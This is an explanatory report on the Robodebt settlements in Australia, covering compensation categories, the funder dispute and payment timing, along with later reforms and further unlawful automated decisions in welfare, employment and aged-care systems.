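In 2017 Nicki, from Brisbane, disputed a $12,000 debt, became frustrated with the appeal process and eventually agreed to pay. The government later refunded the $3,500 or so she had paid, but by then she had lived with the debt for about three years. In The New Daily's *Robodebt victims ‘shattered’ over government payout of $300 each* (2020), she said she had expected to be broke for at least ten years and to have to hide it from her young daughters. She had stopped thinking about holidays or ever owning anything big.

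The refunds also did not cover the interest some people owed on money they had borrowed to pay a debt, or the investment returns others missed by drawing on their superannuation. Ms C, one of the people in Glenn's report, said she had lost her job as a result of dealing with her debt. The roughly 52,000 people who had paid nothing towards an averaged debt received no money, even if the debt had frightened them.

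The debts caused distress whether or not they were correct. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, quoted the Royal Commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". Nina, from Perth, told The New Daily that she had shaken while on the phone to a debt collector and had dreaded the next text message. Services Australia later told people about compensation through letters, texts and online messages, which anyone who had learned to avoid messages about Centrelink debts could easily have missed.

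TRT World reported that the Royal Commission also linked the scheme to multiple deaths by suicide. A full count would have required examining every death among hundreds of thousands of people, often with no record of how the person had felt about the debt.

The cause of a death is even harder to establish. TRT World wrote that the scheme had "caused" suicides, while The Independent described it as "linked" to them. "Linked" is the safer word, because suicide usually has several causes. An inquiry can conclude from relatives' accounts and records that a debt contributed to someone's death, but it can't show that the person would have lived without the debt.

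When he approved the second settlement, Justice Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that there were many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt. Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the hearing, and he praised their courage.

Politicians apologised to the scheme's victims in parliament in 2023, but the apology did not compensate anyone.

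### The 2021 settlement

The parties settled the class action, including its claim for distress, in November 2020. The Commonwealth agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Stuart Robert, the minister, said the payment was interest on the money the government had held.

Services Australia's *explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) explains that each person's share depended on how much they had repaid, when they had repaid it and when they got it back. Someone who had paid $2,000 in 2016 would get more than someone who had paid the same amount in 2019. Someone who had paid only $200 would get very little whenever they paid it, even if the debt had made them ill. The agency made the payments in September 2022, according to its *Robodebt class action settlement*.

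Murphy approved about $8.4 million in legal costs, which left roughly $103.6 million before distribution costs. That comes to about $270 for each of the roughly 381,000 people who had paid, or 14 cents for every dollar the government had taken. At that rate, the woman in the earlier example would have received about $1,030 if she had paid her whole bill of $7,473.18. Most people had paid far less than her bill. About half of the victims stood to get less than $100, according to InDaily Qld's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

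The settlement covered three groups who received nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, which Services Australia sent to group members in November 2025, identifies them by category:

- people with averaged debts who had not paid anything
- people whose averaged debts the department had recalculated, and who had paid no more than the new amount
- people whose debts had never relied on averaging

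Roughly 267,000 of the 648,000 or so people in the class action got no payment. This made sense if the purpose was to pay interest, since the government had not wrongly held any of their money, but less sense if it was to compensate for distress, which people could suffer without having paid anything.

The people who spoke to The New Daily were angry about the amount. Nina said the government might as well have given her a supermarket gift card, and that the payment did not make up for the torment or the effect on her mental health. Nicki said she was devastated that her family's pain was worth so little. But Andrew Grech, a partner at Gordon Legal, said the people leading the case were happy with the outcome.

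Murphy let group members opt out of the class action until 17 September 2021 if they had formally objected. Opting out preserved their right to sue the Commonwealth themselves, but few people on low incomes could have afforded to do so.

A judge approving a settlement must decide whether it falls within the range of fair and reasonable outcomes, which depends largely on what people would probably have won at trial. By 2021, the government had already returned most of the money. The applicants in the class action had later added claims for aggravated damages, which compensate for harm made worse by the wrongdoer's behaviour, and exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Both claims depended on allegations that the Commonwealth had known it was acting unlawfully, and Murphy had seen little evidence of this.

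Given that evidence, approving the settlement was reasonable. A trial would have delayed payment, and people might still have won little more than interest. But the settlement's fairness depended on how complete the evidence was, and the Commonwealth held documents that the group members' lawyers had not seen.

### How the Royal Commission reopened the case

The Royal Commission made public thousands of the Commonwealth's documents, many of which, Beach noted, the Commonwealth had not handed over in the class action. According to the Federal Court of Australia's notice, this was because they were not relevant to the claim as it then stood. This is a little surprising, because the claim had by then been widened to allege that the Commonwealth knew it was acting unlawfully, and the new documents concerned what officials knew.

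On 23 September 2024, two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against Murphy's approval of the settlement. More than three years had passed since the approval, so they first needed an extension of time. In *Knox v Commonwealth*, they argued that if Murphy had seen the new evidence, he could not have found $112 million a reasonable outcome. If they succeeded, the original class action could resume with a claim for misfeasance in public office.

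Beach listed what the group members would have had to prove:

- A public officer did something beyond their legal power.
- They did it while purporting to carry out their public duties.
- They knew it was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They also intended to harm people, knew that harm was likely, or were recklessly indifferent to that risk.
- It caused the harm.

The original negligence claim could have succeeded if officials had merely been careless, but misfeasance is much harder to prove because it depends on their state of mind. The new documents mattered because they showed what officials had read and written about the scheme's legality.

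The claim concerned the conduct of five senior officials, four at DHS and one at DSS. Beach expected the main dispute at a trial to be what each had known or believed. He thought it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth responsible for their actions, because they were its employees, running its program for its financial benefit. He also thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, than for 2015.

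No court has tested these allegations. An appeal court was to hear the case over four days in August 2025, but the parties reached an agreement in mediation on 3 July. They signed the settlement deed on 3 September, and Rowland announced it the next day. The Commonwealth again admitted no liability, and it agreed not to reclaim the $112 million it had already paid.

The new settlement could not take effect while the old one stood. Both sides asked Beach to set aside Murphy's orders approving the 2021 settlement, to avoid the time and expense of an appeal. On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside only the first four of Murphy's orders, added the misfeasance claim to the case and approved the new settlement. The declarations about unlawful debts were in a later order, so they still stand.

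### What the $548.5 million covers

| Part of the settlement | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Administration | $60 million |
| Legal costs | $13.5 million |
| Total | $548.5 million |

The Commonwealth pays administration and legal costs separately from the compensation. A costs referee had assessed reasonable legal costs at nearly $15.5 million, about $2 million more than the settlement allows. The administrator estimated that its work would cost about $56.9 million, or roughly $490 for each person who registered. Some group members objected that $60 million for administration was excessive. Beach replied that the money would not come out of their compensation, and that an independent assessor and the Commonwealth could monitor the spending.

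Beach appointed Gordon Legal to administer the settlement, although the Commonwealth had suggested putting the work out to tender. The contradictors, lawyers the court had appointed to test the arguments for the settlement, favoured a limited tender "on a very close balance". Beach decided that Gordon Legal's experience with the group members mattered more than any likely savings. Many members were vulnerable, and he was concerned that an accounting firm, for example, might put "algorithmic procedures" first.

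Some other payments do come out of the $475 million. The litigation funder gets $35 million, eight people who led the two cases share $170,000, and the contradictors get up to $130,000. That leaves about $439.7 million for victims, plus any interest the fund earns before the administrator pays it out.

### Who can claim, and how much

The settlement puts each eligible person in one of these categories:

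| Category | Who belongs to it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with an averaged debt who paid nothing | $1,000, if they show that it caused them loss |
| 2 | People who paid some or all of an averaged debt | $1,750, with no evidence required |
| 3(a) | People whose averaged debt was later recalculated, and who had paid more than the new amount | $1,750, with no evidence required |
| 3(b) | People whose averaged debt was later recalculated, and who had paid no more than the new amount | $1,000, if they show that it caused them loss |
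| 4 | People whose debts were based only on income details they had supplied | Nothing |
| 5 | People bereaved by a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed, and who developed a psychiatric illness as a result | None, but they can ask for an individual assessment |

Someone with several debts goes into the category that pays the most. The fixed payments are at the top of the ranges in the November notice, $750 to $1,750 and $350 to $1,000.

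A single payment can decide whether someone falls into category 3(a) or 3(b). DHS reduced Ms C's debt to $507.55, but she had already agreed to pay debt collectors $500 at once and $80 a week after that. If she had made only the first payment, she would be in category 3(b) and would have to show some loss to get $1,000, but one more payment would put her in category 3(a), where she could get $1,750 without any evidence.

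Category 4 is the most contentious. Five people objected to excluding it, and one wrote that its members had done nothing wrong. They had received the same kind of letter as everyone else, and some had no doubt been just as upset. But DHS had calculated their debts from information they had provided, so the central legal claim did not apply to them. Beach thought the exclusion fair. It is easy to defend legally, but the result is awkward because someone who found and sent in their old payslips may get nothing, while someone who ignored the letters may get $1,750.

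People in categories 1 to 3 can ask for an individual assessment instead of a fixed payment, and can claim for several kinds of harm:

- **Financial loss.** The debt itself and interest on it do not count, because the refunds and the first settlement dealt with those.
- **Distress and inconvenience**, up to $20,000, where these followed from a financial loss or physical harm.
- **Personal injury**, including a recognised psychiatric illness, up to $50,000. The Federal Court of Australia's notice says that people need supporting material from a medical practitioner.
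- **Aggravated damages**, with no cap.

They can also claim interest on these amounts. If the claims exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce them all by the same proportion. Beach had evidence that the money could probably cover close to 100 per cent of the claims' assessed value.

When someone has died, their estate can claim for the losses they suffered, and for funeral costs if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Relatives and others who were close to the person can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if they are in category 5. They do not have to prove that the debt was the only cause of the death or the illness. Even severe grief does not qualify unless it led to a recognised illness.

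By 6 March 2026 the court had received 467 objections. Gordon Legal sorted those that gave a specific ground under headings, and the totals add up to 42. Fifteen were about whether the overall sum was adequate. Many of the other objections were complaints about Robodebt itself.

One objector pointed out that many people were in severe financial hardship when they received their debts and could not afford to see a doctor, so they may have no medical records from that time. Beach expected the administrator to take a sensible approach to missing documents. The scheme makes some allowance for this, since claims need to be proved only on the balance of probabilities and the administrator can interview people. Even so, people who once had to find payslips from years earlier may now have to find old medical records.

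### How many people did it reach?

Most of the first settlement's payments went straight into people's bank accounts. For the second, people had to register by 6 March 2026, although the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. Services Australia sent notices by post, email, text message or myGov. A group member who did nothing gets no money but is still bound by the settlement, so they have lost the right to sue over the same claims.

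Beach put the number of registered group members at approximately 116,000. How low that is depends on the comparison:

| Group | People | 116,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the class action in 2021 | About 648,000 | 18% |
| People with averaged debts | About 433,000 | 27% |
| People who had paid some of an averaged debt | About 381,000 | 30% |

Beach gave a registration rate of about 34.4 per cent without stating the total he used. The rate implies a total of about 337,000 people, which matches none of the groups in the table. The 27 per cent rate is probably the most useful, since anyone with an averaged debt could at least try to claim. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reported that about 450,000 people had "signed on" to the class action, but most group members had never signed anything.

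Beach thought the rate was "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". The case had received a lot of publicity, which should have encouraged people to register, but he thought many group members probably struggled with any kind of bureaucracy. He therefore did not treat those who had not registered as either supporting or opposing the settlement. He also readmitted 531 people who had opted out earlier and now wanted to take part.

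Two people objected to the registration rule. One argued that vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because they had not needed to the first time. Beach replied that the new settlement was more complicated. That is a good answer for people who have to prove a loss, but less convincing for the about 380,000 people in categories 2 and 3(a). The Commonwealth already knew who they were, had paid most of them in 2022, and needed no evidence from them for a fixed payment.

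People also had to register for a practical reason. Paying $1,750 to all 380,000 would have cost about $665 million, far more than the fund contained. Paying each person $750, the lowest amount in the notice, would have cost $285 million and left about $155 million for everyone else, including people with serious psychiatric injuries. The higher fixed payments were affordable only because most people did not register. Those who registered benefited, but some of those who missed out were probably among the worst affected.

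If the administrator paid out the whole $439.7 million to the 116,000 people who registered, the average would be about $3,800. Few are likely to get that amount. Beach expected a large majority to choose the fixed payments of $1,000 or $1,750, while those with serious injuries may get tens of thousands. For example, if three quarters of those who registered took $1,750, about $287 million would be left for the other 29,000, or around $9,900 each. They may get less, because the administrator can pay only what it assesses their claims to be worth. Any money left over goes back to the Commonwealth.

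### The dispute over the litigation funder

Omni Bridgeway, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of any winnings, had helped fund the Knox case. It asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or $71.25 million. Its agreements with a small number of group members allowed for 20 per cent, but the court had to decide what was fair to the many who had never signed one.

Beach accepted the company's argument that probably no other funder would have taken the case, and that without its money people might have got nothing beyond the first settlement. The company also argued that it was unfair to judge its risk with hindsight, after an early settlement had kept its costs low.

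The Commonwealth and the contradictors wanted to base the payment on what Omni Bridgeway had spent, about $5.9 million. The contradictors suggested $22.7 million, while the Commonwealth gave a range of $5.9 million to $35.3 million. Beach set the payment at $35 million, about six times what the company had spent and 7.4 per cent of the compensation.

He thought 15 per cent was out of proportion to the risk. At first, Omni Bridgeway had committed only to the attempt to reopen the old settlement, with a budget of about $2.3 million plus the Commonwealth's legal costs if the attempt failed. It took on much of the rest after the mediation had succeeded, when little risk was left.

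The lower payment left another $36.25 million in the fund but may not make much difference to victims. Fixed payments stay the same, and the administrator had expected to pay individual claims nearly in full even if Omni Bridgeway got its 15 per cent. If there is enough money for every claim, the saving will go back to the Commonwealth, which had argued for the lower amount. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the dispute may continue for some time because the company is challenging the decision.

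### Tax, benefits and payment dates

Compensation can be taxable, and the government can sometimes use it to recover benefits it has already paid to the person. If compensation counts as income, it can also reduce a person's income support payments. Under any of these rules, the Commonwealth could have taken back part of what it was paying.

The government promised to exempt the payments from all of them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. It prioritised the social security changes, but planned to legislate the income tax exemption only by the end of the 2026–27 financial year. The first people paid may therefore have to rely on an income tax exemption that is not yet law.

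According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people will not have to pay tax on the money or report it as income. But they still have to report changes in their savings and other assets, so a large payment kept in the bank could affect their benefits.

In October 2026, Services Australia said the payments were still expected. Gordon Legal planned to make the fixed payments between then and March 2027, and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. By mid-2028, people who received debts in the scheme's first year will have waited about twelve years for compensation for the harm.

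### What makes up the $2.4 billion?

When Rowland announced the agreement in 2025, she said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Many reports also gave a much larger figure of about $2.4 billion. SBS attributed it to Gordon Legal, which called it "financial redress". It includes all the unlawful debts, even though people had never paid more than half of that money:

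| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled debts that people had not paid | About $1,012 million | 42% |
| Money the government had taken and had to refund | About $751 million | 31% |
| First settlement, including legal costs | $112 million | 5% |
| Second settlement, compensation | $475 million | 20% |
| Second settlement, administration and legal costs | Up to $73.5 million | 3% |
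| Total | About $2,424 million | |

Cancelled debts are the largest part of the total, and together with the refunds they make up nearly three quarters of it. The cancellations relieved people of a real burden but gave them no money, and the refunds returned money that was already theirs.

In 2020, The New Daily put the cancelled debts at $400 million, which may have covered only debts the government was still pursuing. The $1,012 million figure is the difference between the court's totals of $1,763 million demanded and $751 million collected.

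Information Age reported total compensation of $587 million from the two settlements. This figure better reflects what the Commonwealth agreed to pay beyond correcting its own accounts, though it includes the first settlement's legal costs and the funder's share of the second. Excluding those leaves about $543 million for victims, a little under a quarter of the $2.4 billion.

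## Has Australia changed how automated decisions are checked and corrected?

Since Robodebt, Australia has done more to repair its appeals system than to control automated decisions. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish its important rulings, and the government has revived an expert council that looks for problems across many decisions. But in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had not followed the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation in the tool it uses to assess older people for home care. Unlawful decisions have also been found in Centrelink's older debts and in the system that cancels job-seekers' payments.

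### What the government promised

The government responded to the Royal Commission in November 2023. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, though some only "in principle", meaning that it agreed with the aim but had another method in mind or wanted more time to think. It rejected a closing observation that Parliament should repeal the freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents. This was apparently the 57th item in the commission's own count.

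The government could accept some recommendations without making the reforms they described. Holmes had asked only that it "consider" a law on automation and a body to audit automated systems.

| Recommendation | Answer | What the government committed to in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A legal framework for automation, with published business rules (17.1) | Accepted | Considering legislation |
| A body to audit automated decisions (17.2) | Accepted | Considering a new or expanded body |
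| No recovery while a debt is in dispute (18.1) | Accepted | Improving recovery practices, with no promise to pause |
| A six-year limit on recovery (18.2) | In principle | Considering time limits, with no promise of six years |
| Reporting significant tribunal decisions to senior officials (20.1 to 20.3) | Accepted | Better internal procedures and training |
| Publishing significant first-tier decisions (20.4) | Accepted | Legislation |
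| Restoring the Administrative Review Council (20.5) | Accepted | Legislation |
| A duty to assist the Ombudsman, and direct access to records (21.1 and 21.2) | Accepted | Legislation |
| Lawyers to oversee replies to the Ombudsman (21.3) | In principle | Keeping people involved in a matter from leading the reply |
| A log of the Ombudsman's communications (21.4) | Accepted | Nothing new, as the Ombudsman already required one |
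| Keeping the Ombudsman's power to refer legal questions to the tribunal (21.5) | Accepted | Legislation |

The government made its firmest promises about the tribunal and the Ombudsman. It was already writing a law to replace the AAT, so it could add Holmes's ideas with little extra work. Its promises on debts were much vaguer, possibly because pausing or limiting recovery would reduce the money it collected.

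Officials had already changed some practices by the time the government replied. In November 2022 the head of DSS issued guidance on requesting and finalising legal advice, and in May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department sent initial guidance on draft advice to the heads of legal teams across the public service. It would now be harder to leave advice like the Clayton Utz draft unfinished, although officials could ignore guidance more easily than a law.

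### Rules and audits for automated systems

Holmes wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the system worked. She also wanted agencies to publish their "business rules", the instructions a system follows. If DHS had published its averaging rule in July 2016, a welfare lawyer or an academic like Whiteford could have seen the problem before the full rollout.

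The government said it would consider review rights and transparency when it looked at new legislation. It mentioned allowing independent scrutiny of automated systems but did not promise to publish their rules.

It also relied on planned changes to privacy law. Organisations would have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they used in important automated decisions, and people would be able to ask for meaningful information about how those decisions were made. Parliament passed the disclosure requirement in late 2024, which starts on 10 December 2026, but did not include the right to ask for information in that law.

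Disclosure of this kind would have done little to help people with Robodebts. DHS already told them it was using tax office information, but not what it would do with the figures.

In 2017 Glenn could only suggest that DHS test its own debts. An outside audit body with its own powers could have been more useful, because it could have taken a few hundred debts calculated by income averaging, obtained the payslips and compared the results.

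Holmes's recommendation describes audits of a system's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but does not mention whether the system follows the law. The main fault of Robodebt's software was that it correctly carried out an unlawful instruction. An auditor who checked only whether the system worked as designed could have missed this.

By October 2026 there was little sign that either recommendation had changed how a major new system operated. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had complied with neither in its aged-care assessments. One department could not have set up a government-wide auditor, so the finding on recommendation 17.2 presumably means that no such body was checking the department's system.

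### Disputed debts and old debts

Holmes wanted Services Australia to stop collecting most debts while people were disputing them. The government promised fair, empathetic and respectful debt recovery "within the underpinning legal framework", but did not commit to pausing collection.

Holmes also wanted Parliament to restore a time limit on proceedings to recover social security debts. The Commonwealth once had, in effect, six years to bring them, but Parliament removed the limit in 2016, the year DHS automated Robodebt. Holmes saw no reason to treat people who had received benefits differently from other debtors. The government said it would consider "appropriate" time limits as part of a wider review of how it raised and recovered debts.

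A six-year limit would have only partly protected people from Robodebt, because DHS mostly asked about income from the previous six financial years. Its effect would also depend on whether the six years start at the overpayment or when officials discover it. But with a limit, people would at least know how long they might need their payslips.

Better payroll data may do more to prevent another scheme based on annual averages. Most employers now use Single Touch Payroll to send pay details to the tax office each time they pay their staff. The government said this data allowed Services Australia to fill in people's income reports in advance. Since 7 December 2020, Centrelink has also counted wages when the employer pays them instead of when the person earns them. Officials have far less reason to divide up an annual total now that they have a figure for each payday and count wages by when they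 are paid.

Holmes had also asked for legal advice on the exchange of data between Services Australia and the tax office. Both agencies obtained outside advice, which confirmed that they were complying with privacy, tax and social security law. The advice covers how they share the data but does not establish that every later use of it is lawful.

### How the new tribunal deals with recurring problems

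The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 requires the new tribunal to publish any decision that reaches an important legal conclusion or could significantly affect how the government makes policy or runs its programs. The rule addresses the old tribunal's practice of keeping its first-tier decisions private. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet outlined it in 2023 and said the tribunal could remove names where privacy required it.

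The act also created a guidance and appeals panel. The tribunal's president can send it cases that raise issues significant to administrative decision-making. People who disagree with a decision can ask the president to send it to the panel on the same ground, or because it may contain an error that affected the result. Other tribunal members must take the panel's decisions into account when they hear similar cases.

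If these rules had existed in March 2017, Carney's first decision against averaging would almost certainly have met the test for publication. The president could also have sent one of the next averaging cases to the panel. The members who later accepted averaging in 114 cases would then have had to consider the panel's decision.

But DHS could have kept averaging the income of people who did not appeal, because the panel's decisions guide only the tribunal. The department would, however, have found it much harder to claim that the legal question was open, and lawyers would have had a public ruling to take to the Federal Court.

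The system also depends on somebody recognising that a case is significant. If a department drops a debt before the hearing, as Centrelink did with Masterton's, the tribunal may never make a decision to publish. The tribunal's president can report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, but only those that appear in the cases it hears.

Holmes therefore wanted Services Australia and DSS to watch for important decisions as well. Under their joint procedure for this, the Standing Operational Statement, Services Australia has to tell DSS about significant tribunal decisions and report on its active cases every month. In 2023 the two departments were updating the statement so that these cases would reach senior officials.

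Progress was slow, and in 2024 Services Australia still had no agency-wide plan for learning from cases it had lost. A monthly list of these cases is useful only if someone has to decide whether each loss affects other people.

The restored Administrative Review Council could help with this. An earlier government had stopped funding the old council. The new one advises on the administrative review system, writes guidance for officials and looks for systemic problems. In 2025 it was running an inquiry into social security decisions. It can tell the government that a deadline is missing or that an agency keeps making the same mistake, but it cannot correct anyone's debt.

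### Stronger powers for the Ombudsman

In 2017, the Ombudsman's office had to rely on DSS to find and hand over the department's legal advice. The government promised to change this by giving the Ombudsman direct access to agencies' records, like the access the Auditor-General already had. It also promised to place public servants under a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It made both promises for the separate taxation ombudsman too.

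The government was less enthusiastic about having departmental lawyers oversee replies to the Ombudsman, because some agencies have no legal division and the lawyers may have been involved in the matter themselves. The second objection is reasonable, given that Holmes had criticised the legal advice on Robodebt at both departments. The government's alternative was to prevent anyone directly involved from leading or overseeing the reply.

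The Ombudsman can also ask the tribunal for an opinion on a legal question that comes up in an investigation. Holmes wanted this power to continue under the new tribunal. In 2017, the Ombudsman's staff and the departments disagreed about whether the law allowed averaging. The Ombudsman could have put the question to the tribunal instead of leaving it out of his report.

None of the five recommendations would let the Ombudsman order an agency to stop. He can get better evidence and publish his findings, but ministers and departments still decide whether to act.

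### Income apportionment

The Ombudsman's investigation into income apportionment shows how long a faulty calculation can last even when officials use real payslips. An employer's pay period often overlaps two Centrelink fortnights. For many years, Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered and assigned each day's share to the fortnight it fell in. But the law at the time generally required officials to work out when the person had actually earned the money.

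Suppose a woman's payslip shows $700 for a 14-day pay period. The first seven days, when she worked all her shifts, fall in one Centrelink fortnight, and the other seven fall in the next. Apportionment spreads the $700 evenly at $50 a day, which puts $350 in each fortnight. The table uses the same illustrative payment rates as the earlier Robodebt examples.

| | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Total |
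|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $700.00 | $0.00 | $700.00 |
| Correct payment | $187.40 | $530.00 | $717.40 |
| Apportioned earnings | $350.00 | $350.00 | $700.00 |
| Payment on apportioned earnings | $397.40 | $397.40 | $794.80 |

If she received benefits in both fortnights, apportionment would give her $77.40 too much, because the free area would apply to her wages twice. But if her job ended after those shifts and she started receiving benefits only in the second fortnight, apportionment would count $350 of income in a fortnight when she earned nothing. Centrelink would have been right to pay her $530, but apportionment would produce a debt of $132.60.

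This is similar to what Robodebt did, but over weeks instead of a year. The errors were therefore usually smaller, and they could be in either direction.

According to The Mandarin's *Services Australia in ombud hotseat over unlawful income apportionment*, Centrelink had been apportioning income unlawfully since 2003. The agencies responsible learned of the problem in October 2020. Iain Anderson, Ombudsman by the time of the 2023 investigation, criticised Services Australia for not telling his office sooner. The delay is striking because the office was already following the agency's work on Robodebt refunds in October 2020.

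In 2023 officials had about 100,000 actual and potential debts to recalculate. Anderson thought DSS's instructions for this work needed further development. He also said nobody knew how many other people might have unlawful or inaccurate debts, or might have received too little.

The problem probably also affected some people whose Robodebts DHS had "corrected". Ms D's payslips gave a much better figure than averaging did, but if her pay periods did not match Centrelink's fortnights, staff may have used apportionment to calculate it.

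The debts were hard to recalculate because payslips often show the total for a pay period rather than the pay for each shift. Services Australia paused recovery of affected debts, and it took a court ruling to settle how to recalculate them. By 2025, almost five years had passed since the agencies discovered the problem.

That year the government waived some debts, offered payments to some of the people affected, and changed the law retrospectively to validate the old calculations. This was very different from the blanket cancellation of averaged Robodebts.

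Under the approach used to correct Robodebt debts, the government would have cancelled the woman's false debt of $132.60 and refunded anything she had paid. A retrospective law can make the same debt valid even though she earned nothing in that fortnight. She would then get relief only if she qualified for a waiver or a payment.

There are good reasons not to cancel every apportioned debt. Many people had earned money they had not reported, the average error was probably small, and some people had gained from the method. Tracing every affected payment since 2003 would also be an enormous job, and the missing shift records might never be found.

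Making people pay for Centrelink's error is harder to justify, especially if they could not afford to challenge it before the law changed. The government could have validated the calculations that favoured people and cancelled the debts from those that did not, but this would have cost more. Holmes had expected the public to oppose a retrospective law legalising Robodebt. Apportionment was older, more technical and much less well known, which may have made a retrospective law validating it easier to pass.

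### Cancelled payments for job-seekers

In August 2025 Anderson reported on another fault that had gone unnoticed while a computer system was working much as its designers intended. People on unemployment payments must meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments or applying for jobs, and a set of rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework determines what happens when they do not. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia makes many of the decisions.

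In 2022 Parliament required officials to decide whether to cancel a person's payment after finding that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing an obligation. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody added this step to the software, which cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded the missed obligation.

Part of the reason was that the change was not supposed to require new systems or processes. People also wrongly assumed that the DEWR staff who drafted the law knew how the automated system worked.

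The system unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025), a response to the Ombudsman's report by the charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence. Some of these people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but each decision was unlawful because no official did.

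The fault went unnoticed for about 17 months, until outside lawyers found it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* noted that DEWR's own quality checks had missed it. An appeal was unlikely to reveal it either, because someone who received a cancellation notice had no way of knowing that an official should have made one more decision.

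DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. If they continued at their average rate of about 36 a month, the system cancelled around 350 more payments in that time, and each person affected could have lost the money they lived on. This rough estimate suggests that more than a third of the harm came after the department received the warning.

The Brotherhood of St. Laurence reported that further errors led the system to cancel another 45 people's payments even after the pause began. Added to the earlier count, that makes 1,009, which is consistent with the more than 1,000 reported by Brookes in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*.

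In a June 2025 review, still unpublished when the Ombudsman reported, Deloitte found that the computer system had become "increasingly unstable" and more likely to produce unintended results. DEWR had identified five IT errors, dating back to 2018. The software was unreliable as well as inconsistent with the law, and adding the missing step would not have solved both problems.

Parliament had also tried to prevent unfair treatment by digital systems. Its 2022 changes required protections for job-seekers who used these systems, but more than three years later DEWR still had not created them. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* quotes Anderson, who considered the delay unreasonable and thought that an agency should act "as soon as reasonably practicable" where a law sets no deadline. The delay is a warning for the Robodebt reforms, because even safeguards that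 Parliament has passed may not be put into practice.

DEWR accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations that applied to it. It agreed not to restart automated cancellations until its systems complied with the law, and it began reviewing the affected cases one by one and paying compensation. Individual reviews make sense for about 1,000 people, but they would have been far slower for the 525,648 debts in the Robodebt refund program.

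Anderson also warned every agency to keep its automated decisions in line with the law and to test them continually. In December 2025 he published a second report on the cancellations. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted its recommendations too, in the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

The wider compliance system kept running. The Australian Greens' *Labor must end their unlawful jobseeker obligations system*, a press release from an opposing party, reports 321,995 payment suspensions affecting 205,870 people between May and July 2025. These cases are separate from the 1,009, because a suspension holds a payment back while a cancellation ends it. The party also cited a September review that found the lawfulness of the suspensions could not be assured. The suspensions may still have been lawful, but after Robodebt one would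 expect a department to establish that before suspending so many payments.

### An aged-care result that assessors could not change

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded help an older Australian can receive at home through a program called Support at Home. An assessor first interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

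The aged care assessment system uses fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, but its answers come from a complicated assessment. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* describes 11 assessment tools within the IAT, each with its own error rate. Experts estimated how much support different answers should lead to, and there is no public evidence that anyone tested those estimates against the care people needed.

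The program has eight funding levels, from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. Placing someone one level too low can cost them between $5,300 and $20,000 a year in support.

Under the new system, assessors cannot change the result even if they think it is clearly wrong. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove their power to override it, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department argued that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out more consistently and fairly.

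Consistency is a reasonable argument for using an algorithm. Two assessors may disagree about the same person, and some may recommend more support because they feel sorry for a client. But a consistent method can also make the same mistake for everyone with an unusual illness. Instead of removing assessors' power to change a result, the department could have required them to give written reasons and checked whether some changed too many.

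#### What the Ombudsman found

In his report of 26 October 2026, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law did not allow assessors to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. He said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

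One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the report, points out that one complaint cannot show how well the whole system works. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people received wrong ones.

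The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after the algorithm was first used to decide cases. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. If they could not test the algorithm this way, publication would only partly meet Holmes's recommendation.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's large amount of data therefore does not show that the final version worked, especially without the override.

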